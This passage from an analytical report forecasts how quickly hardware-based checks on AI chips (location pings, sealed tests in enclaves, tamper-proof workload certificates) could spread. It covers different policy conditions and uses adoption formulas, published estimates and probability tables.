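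None of the seven cases involved rival governments. Nobody has the power over both the United States and China that browser makers have over websites. The two governments would have to negotiate, and each would have to judge that the evidence it received was worth the evidence it gave away. The commercial cases involved no such negotiation, so a treaty would probably take longer than they suggest.

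### Reasons to expect faster spread

A few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips. If NVIDIA decided to include a verification feature, the feature would reach most new chips outside China within a generation or two, much as Apple's Secure Enclave reached iPhones. But Ansari warns that chipmaking may stay concentrated enough to make such checks enforceable for only about as long as engineers need to develop them.

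There are also few buyers. HTTPS adoption depended on millions of website owners, many of whom had never thought about it, whereas a rule for AI training could start with a dozen companies. But large buyers have more influence over their suppliers. Intel redesigned SGX attestation to suit its data-centre customers, and AI developers could use their influence to keep checks weak.

AI companies also add new chips quickly. If the total computing power of AI chips doubled every year, chips more than three years old would make up at most an eighth of it, so a feature built into every new chip would soon cover most of the total. The old chips would still be enough for a secret project, so an agreement would have to count them separately. PCs took much longer to replace, which partly explains the TPM's 17 years.

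Political interest in hardware-based verification is stronger than it ever was in privacy technologies, as the progress of the Chip Security Act through Congress suggests. Most of it concerns keeping chips out of China, which favours location checks over the other two. Political interest can also fade quickly. A single order ended the Census Bureau's use of differential privacy, and a new administration revoked the rule that made American developers report large training runs.

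These advantages mainly affect whether chips have a feature and whether owners switch it on, while the disadvantages mainly affect whether a suspicious outsider can rely on the result. Forecasts based on the histories of privacy technologies may therefore underestimate how fast AI checks will become available and overestimate how much outsiders can rely on them.

### Are these the right histories?

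A critic could argue that the comparison fails because customers chose privacy technologies, whereas governments would impose verification. A better precedent might be the digital tachograph, which records how long a lorry driver has been at the wheel. The haulage company owns the lorry and gains little from the device, but the European Union made it compulsory, so nobody had to persuade hauliers that it would raise revenue. After a serious AI accident, governments might act faster than any market has.

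The objection is strong enough to rule out applying the privacy technologies' adoption time of ten to twenty years directly to AI chips. How long browser makers took to act on HTTPS is weak evidence of how long Congress will take to pass a chip rule. A forecast has to estimate the probability of a legal requirement separately.

Compulsion does not remove technical barriers, however, and the histories help to identify them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the mechanisms that governments could set up quickly with enough political will from those that need work well in advance. The latter include flexHEG devices, data centres that both sides trust, and a record of existing chips. The paper estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing machines would take one to three years.

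The tachograph supports the same point. The EU adopted the law introducing the digital version in 1998, but new lorries did not have to carry one until May 2006. Some drivers then learned to defeat it by holding a magnet near the sensor. The law overcame hauliers' lack of interest, but manufacturers still had to build a secure device and inspectors had to check for tampering.

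## How soon each mechanism could spread

Before a check on AI chips can spread, somebody has to want it enough to require it or pay for it. Engineers then have to build it, and owners have to buy enough new machines, or alter enough old ones, for it to cover most of their computing. A forecast can estimate the years each step takes and add them up:

time to wide use = time to a rule or commercial motive + design time + time to fill the installed base

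The sum is too long when the steps overlap, as they do if engineers begin before a law passes. Keeping the steps separate is still useful because they depend on different people and published estimates often omit one. The last term is the easiest to calculate.

### How quickly new chips take over

Suppose that from some date every new AI chip has a certain feature, that nobody retires old chips, and that the total computing power of the installed base doubles every *T* years. Call the total on that date *S*. After *t* years the total is *S* × 2<sup>t/T</sup>, and the old chips still supply *S* of it. Their share has therefore fallen to 2<sup>−t/T</sup>, and the chips with the feature supply the rest:

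share with the feature = 1 − 2<sup>−t/T</sup>

If computing power doubles every year, *T* is 1. The new chips supply 50% of the total after one year, 75% after two and 87.5% after three.

Growth has been faster than that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. When sales have grown steadily for a few years, recent sales make up most of the installed base, so the installed base grows at nearly the same rate as sales. That makes *T* about 0.75.

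The last column below shows a fleet that does not grow, such as one at a company that keeps 1,000 servers and replaces 200 a year.

| Years after every new chip has the feature | Share if computing power doubles every year | Share if it doubles every nine months | Share in a fixed fleet replaced over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 75% | 84% | 40% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 94% | 60% |
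| 4 | 94% | 97.5% | 80% |
| 5 | 97% | 99% | 100% |

The formula fits an earlier generation of chips fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's Ampere chips supplied 4% of the computing power of all NVIDIA AI chips in the spring of 2020, 49% a year later and 87% by the end of 2022. The total was growing about 2.3-fold a year, so the formula gives 57% after one year and 88% after two and a half. The actual share after one year was lower because NVIDIA was still selling older chips.

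Ignoring retirements has little effect on these estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out that computing power has grown so quickly that most of it would come from chips shipped in the previous two years even if none ever wore out. The growth rate is a bigger source of uncertainty. An earlier Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 would put the feature on 70% of computing power after one year and 91% after two. Growth may also be slowing, though the evidence is not statistically significant.

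Epoch AI also allows about three months for new chips to reach a data centre and start working. At the current growth rate, a feature on every new chip would therefore cover half of all AI computing power in about a year, and 90% in just under three years.

These percentages don't measure the absolute amount of old computing power, which does not shrink. Epoch's best guess is that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. If every chip made after that date had the feature, the old chips would make up only 6% of total computing power by the end of 2028, but they would still be equivalent to 16 million H100s. One per cent of that is equivalent to 160,000 H100s, more than xAI put into its Memphis data centre in 2024, so a treaty would have to count the old chips separately.

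The formula also holds only if every chip designer adds the feature. NVIDIA supplies a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. If only NVIDIA added the feature, the share of computing power that has it would be about 50% after two years (60% of 84%) and could never pass about 60%.

### Published estimates and what they leave out

The fullest set of time estimates is in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which dates from November 2024.

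| Mechanism | Years to design and put in place |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Under 1 |
| Secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure added to existing machines | 1–3 |
| Enclaves on AI chips | 1–4 |
| Data centre that both sides trust | 1–6 |
| Location checks by ping | 2–4 |
| New AI chips with stronger security, including filling the installed base | 2–5 |
| FlexHEG devices | 2–5 |

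These ranges assume that governments worldwide are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The paper calls its assumptions "very optimistic" and expresses low confidence in most of the figures. In effect, it sets the first term of the sum to zero. The ranges also count from the start of a serious effort. Had one begun when the paper was published, flexHEG devices would have arrived between late 2026 and late 2029, but no flexHEG project seemed to be active by early 2026.

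One of the estimates can already be partly checked. NVIDIA announced its location tool 13 months after the paper's date, well ahead of the estimated two to four years. But the estimate was for a mechanism that could withstand a state able to take the chips apart, and NVIDIA's tool offers no proven defence against that. A mechanism good enough for export control can arrive years before one good enough for a treaty.

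CNAS's January 2024 estimates also depend on the opponent. It thought firmware for existing chips would take months, and hardware that could withstand an openly hostile state would take four to eight years. It expected chip companies to do the work, but so far most tamper-proofing projects have come from philanthropists and small start-ups.

In early 2026, an independent forecaster took a year off CNAS's range to account for progress already made, then allowed three to five years to replace the chips in major data centres. On this estimate, fully tamper-proof hardware could be in wide use between 2032 and 2037. Tamper-evident parts fitted to existing machines, combined with occasional inspections, could be in wide use between 2029 and 2033. Waiting for governments to draft a policy first would add about a year to each range. The forecaster presented these dates as feasible rather than likely.

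The forecast of three to five years looks too long for new chips to make up half of the installed base, and about right for them to make up nearly all of it. The forecast assumed that computing power grows 1.65-fold a year. At that rate, new chips would match the computing power of the old stock in 1.4 years. The rest of the three to five years allowed for slower production and for installation.

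The same forecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States would enact a location requirement for exported chips before 2028. Most of that probability came from two routes, an amendment to the annual defence bill and an executive order, at about 20% each. The amendment has since become much more likely, because the chip security measures have probably reached the final defence bill. The forecaster also gave a 50% chance that tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware would be on sale before 2030, but only about 15% if no government had asked for it.

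Treaties are harder to predict. In early 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a US–China treaty on AI by 2030 at about 19%. They made that forecast before the autumn's calls to slow AI development, and a treaty could count even if it included no hardware checks.

### Forecasts under three conditions

The forecasts below are this reference's own estimates. They count from the end of 2026, so a total of three years means the end of 2029. If a forecast's condition holds, the true date should fall within its range about two times in three.

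Under the first condition, no government requires the mechanism, and it spreads only for commercial reasons. The second condition is a US mandate, meaning that American law or regulation requires that particular mechanism. Under the third, the United States and China sign an agreement between the end of 2028 and the end of 2032 that depends on the mechanism. The two-to-six-year timing is an assumption, not a prediction that anyone will sign.

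A mechanism counts as available when a product that does the job is on sale. It counts as activated when owners have switched it on for half of the computing power it should cover, or 90% for an agreement. Sealed tests need only a few servers, so they count as activated when at least three leading developers have had a new model tested this way.

| Mechanism | Condition | Rule or motive | Design | Fill | Sum in years |
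|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | No mandate | 0 | 0 | 2–5 | 2–5 |
| Location checks | US mandate | 1–2 | 0–1 | 1 | 2–4 |
| Location checks | Agreement | 2–6 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 4–11 |
| Sealed tests | No mandate | 0 | 1–2 | 2–5 | 3–7 |
| Sealed tests | US mandate | 2–4 | 0 | 1 | 3–5 |
| Sealed tests | Agreement | 2–6 | 1–4 | 0 | 3–10 |
| Tamper-proof workload certificates | No mandate | 2–5 | 4–8 | Not expected | – |
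| Tamper-proof workload certificates | US mandate | 2–4 | 4–8 | 1 | 7–13 |
| Tamper-proof workload certificates | Agreement | 2–6 | 2–5 | 1–3 | 5–14 |

**Location checks.** The first two terms are zero even without a mandate, because NVIDIA already has the tool and its own reasons to promote it. Its Blackwell chips began shipping in quantity in late 2024. After two years of growth, they and their successors would make up as much as 84% of NVIDIA's installed computing power, or about half of the world's.

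Activation is far behind. The 100,000 GPUs that the tool covered in November 2026 would be under 2% of the world's end-2025 total even if each were equivalent to three H100s. NVIDIA's new requirement for neoclouds will raise that share, but it doesn't apply to other foreign owners, which is why the estimate is two to five years.

For the US mandate, the first term is the one-year deadline in the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act, plus up to a year of delay. The row assumes that the Commerce Department requires pings. If it accepts periodic audits instead, the row without a mandate is the better guide. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. An export rule would therefore cover only the remaining 18% or so, apart from smuggled chips.

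An agreement would need signing keys that a state could not extract. The published estimate for developing an added secure processor is one to two years. Fitting them to existing machines might take another year, while waiting for new chips to reach 90% of the total would take three years.

**Sealed tests.** NVIDIA is already extending confidential mode to larger groups of GPUs for commercial reasons, so one to two years should be enough to adapt the software for testing large models. After that, each developer's lawyers and security engineers have to agree to a test, which could take two to five years without a mandate. A mandate would shorten this to about a year, but no bill requiring such tests seems close to passing.

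Under an agreement, the fill term would disappear because one guarded site would be enough. The design term would be longer because both governments would have to accept the hardware. If they insisted on new chips, the published upper limit of six years for a shared data centre would be more realistic than four.

**Tamper-proof workload certificates.** The design times differ because the published estimates assume different levels of urgency. CNAS's estimate of four to eight years fits an ordinary law, which chip companies would obey without hurrying. The estimate of two to five years in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* fits governments alarmed enough to sign a treaty. That range already includes the time for the new chips to spread through the installed base, but the table adds another one to three years for this because the estimate relies on such favourable assumptions.

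Without a mandate, only the enclosures are likely to find buyers, among companies that install their models on customers' machines.

Reliance on a mechanism comes later than any of these sums, so the next table adds one to two years for a trial period in which a regulator learns how often honest owners fail the check. Individual refusals could come sooner. For example, NVIDIA could withhold chips from a neocloud in 2027.

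| Mechanism | Condition | Available | Activated | Relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | No mandate | Already, from NVIDIA | 2028–2031 | 2029–2033 |
| Location checks | US mandate | 2027–2029 from all US designers | 2028–2030 | 2029–2032 |
| Location checks | Agreement | 2029–2034 | 2030–2037 | 2031–2039 |
| Sealed tests | No mandate | 2027–2028 | 2029–2033 | 2030–2035, if at all |
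| Sealed tests | US mandate | 2027–2028 | 2029–2031 | 2030–2033 |
| Sealed tests | Agreement | 2029–2036 | 2029–2036 | 2030–2038 |
| Tamper-proof workload certificates | No mandate | 2032–2039, enclosures only | Not expected | Not expected |
| Tamper-proof workload certificates | US mandate | 2032–2038 | 2033–2039 | 2034–2041 |
| Tamper-proof workload certificates | Agreement | 2030–2037 | 2031–2040 | 2032–2042 |

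The low end of each range is the sum of the low figures for every step, and the high end is the sum of the high figures. This makes the ranges wider than a careful statistician would make them, because the steps are unlikely to all run late together. The extra width seems justified because projects can overrun as badly as Kahneman's curriculum did, and nobody has yet built the key parts of a tamper-proof workload certificate.

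Under a US mandate, location checks would take about four to seven years to go from NVIDIA's announcement in December 2025 to routine reliance. That is much closer to how long HTTPS took to spread once browser makers began to push it than to the ten to twenty years the privacy technologies took. Tamper-proof certificates would probably take about ten to twenty years from the first designs in 2024.

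How much weight to give each row depends on how likely its condition is.

| Event | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| US law requires some security mechanism on exported AI chips by the end of 2027 | 75% |
| A US rule specifically requires location pings by the end of 2029 | 45% |
| US law requires sealed tests with secret questions by the end of 2030 | 20% |
| US law requires tamper-proof workload certificates by the end of 2030 | 5% |
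| The United States and China sign an agreement that depends on chip-based checks by the end of 2032 | 15% |

The last figure is lower than the one from Metaculus, even though it allows two more years, because many possible treaties would rely on inspectors and intelligence agencies instead of chips. The first two figures differ because the House committee's text gives the Commerce Department discretion. If the department has not proposed a ping requirement by the end of 2028, the forecast for location checks under a US mandate will be too early.

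### What could bring a rule forward

Pressure to slow AI development grew quickly in 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would include outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Later that month, according to The Next Web, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

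These plans would create demand for evidence that developers cannot easily produce today. A government can block a training run only if it knows about the run. To show that a new model had completed its 90-day wait, a company would need a trustworthy record of what its chips were doing. A workload certificate provides that record.

OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text, as the measure for the limits. It suits a sealed test unusually well because the text could stay secret and the enclave would need to release only one number. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in December that the measure is easy to game. A sealed test would still let a developer submit a weaker model than its best.

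If the leading developers adopted such limits, they might want sealed tests of each other's models without any law. Voluntary adoption could then take one or two years instead of two to five. The effect on workload certificates would be smaller, because every estimate of their design time is far longer than a 90-day wait. The first waits would therefore have to rely on staff, contracts and evaluators. Amodei's plan already relies partly on evaluators inside the companies, which reduces the need for enclaves. The plan also has opponents close to President Trump. His adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

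A disaster could shorten the first term much more. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the 11 September 2001 attacks and the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that rivals can cooperate quickly after a severe scare. Seventeen days after the attacks, the United Nations Security Council required every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on most nuclear tests about nine months after the missile crisis.

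The test ban is only a mildly encouraging precedent for verification. The negotiators had disagreed for years about how many inspections to allow, and they reached a deal by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. A hurried agreement on AI might likewise cover only what each side could already check for itself.

### What could speed up the engineering

The simplest way to save time is to start developing verification technology before anyone requires it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that if the US government takes over the development of AI that matches humans at all cognitive tasks, the project should include a team to develop verification technology, including chip features, in case the government later wants an agreement. Finishing the design before the two sides signed would reduce the estimated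 time to activate tamper-proof certificates under an agreement from 5–14 years to 3–9.

AI could do some of the programming and code review. Petrie and colleagues hope that better programming assistants will reduce the cost of keeping verification software up to date. They also imagine AI systems writing the programs that check claims about workloads, while other AI systems, given at least as much computing power, look for mistakes in those programs. Code review took most of the time in the sealed tests of 2024 and 2026, so this help could make each test much quicker to arrange. But both sides would have to trust the AI reviewer, which would be difficult if one of them had built it.

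Physical hardware gains less. A factory still needs time to make the chips, and a laboratory still has to attack them to test their security. Enclosures also need long trials to measure how often they give false alarms. If each one gave a false alarm once a century on average, engineers would need about 1,000 years of combined running time to see ten. They could run 1,000 enclosures for a year or, with more money, 4,000 for three months.

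Better AI would also help attackers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* warns that checks designed against today's threats are unlikely to withstand highly capable AI systems. Engineers might therefore finish a design sooner but also have to replace it sooner.

Accepting tamper-evident hardware in place of tamper-proof would also cut the design time, but the two sides would then have to agree on inspections.

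### Covering fewer chips, or using the ones already there

A rule could take effect before a mechanism reaches the whole installed base. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Checking only their largest clusters would take a few purchasing decisions and cover most of the work that worries regulators. It would miss Google and Meta, which also had large shares, and anyone who moved a secret project elsewhere.

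Some checks need no new chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* describes one that limits the connections between groups of chips, and estimates that it would take less than two years to put in place. Suppose an operator claims to be running trained models for customers on 128 groups of 128 H100s. Chips within a group keep their fast links, but each group may exchange only 125 kilobytes a second with the others, which is enough to receive questions and send back written answers.

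Training a large model across the groups would require sending far more data between them. In the paper's worked example, the slow links would limit training to about 12.5 tokens a second. Even if the operator compressed the data 100-fold, training would run about 2,000 times slower than Meta's did for its largest Llama 3.1 model. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing the operator's code.

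The limit has several weaknesses. It would probably block services that generate images or video, because those need to send more data. Researchers are also getting better at training over slow connections. If developers eventually spend most of their computing on generating training data with existing models, they could do that work inside the separate groups, where the limit would not slow it.

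Rapid growth in computing power shortens the last term more than any of these measures, but an agreement could stop that growth. If the two governments also capped the number of new AI chips, new chips would only replace old ones. With chips replaced every five years, a feature on every new chip would take two and a half years to cover half of all computing power, instead of about one with continued growth, and four and a half years to cover 90%, instead of just under three. Negotiators who wanted both a cap and built-in checks would save time by requiring the checks first.
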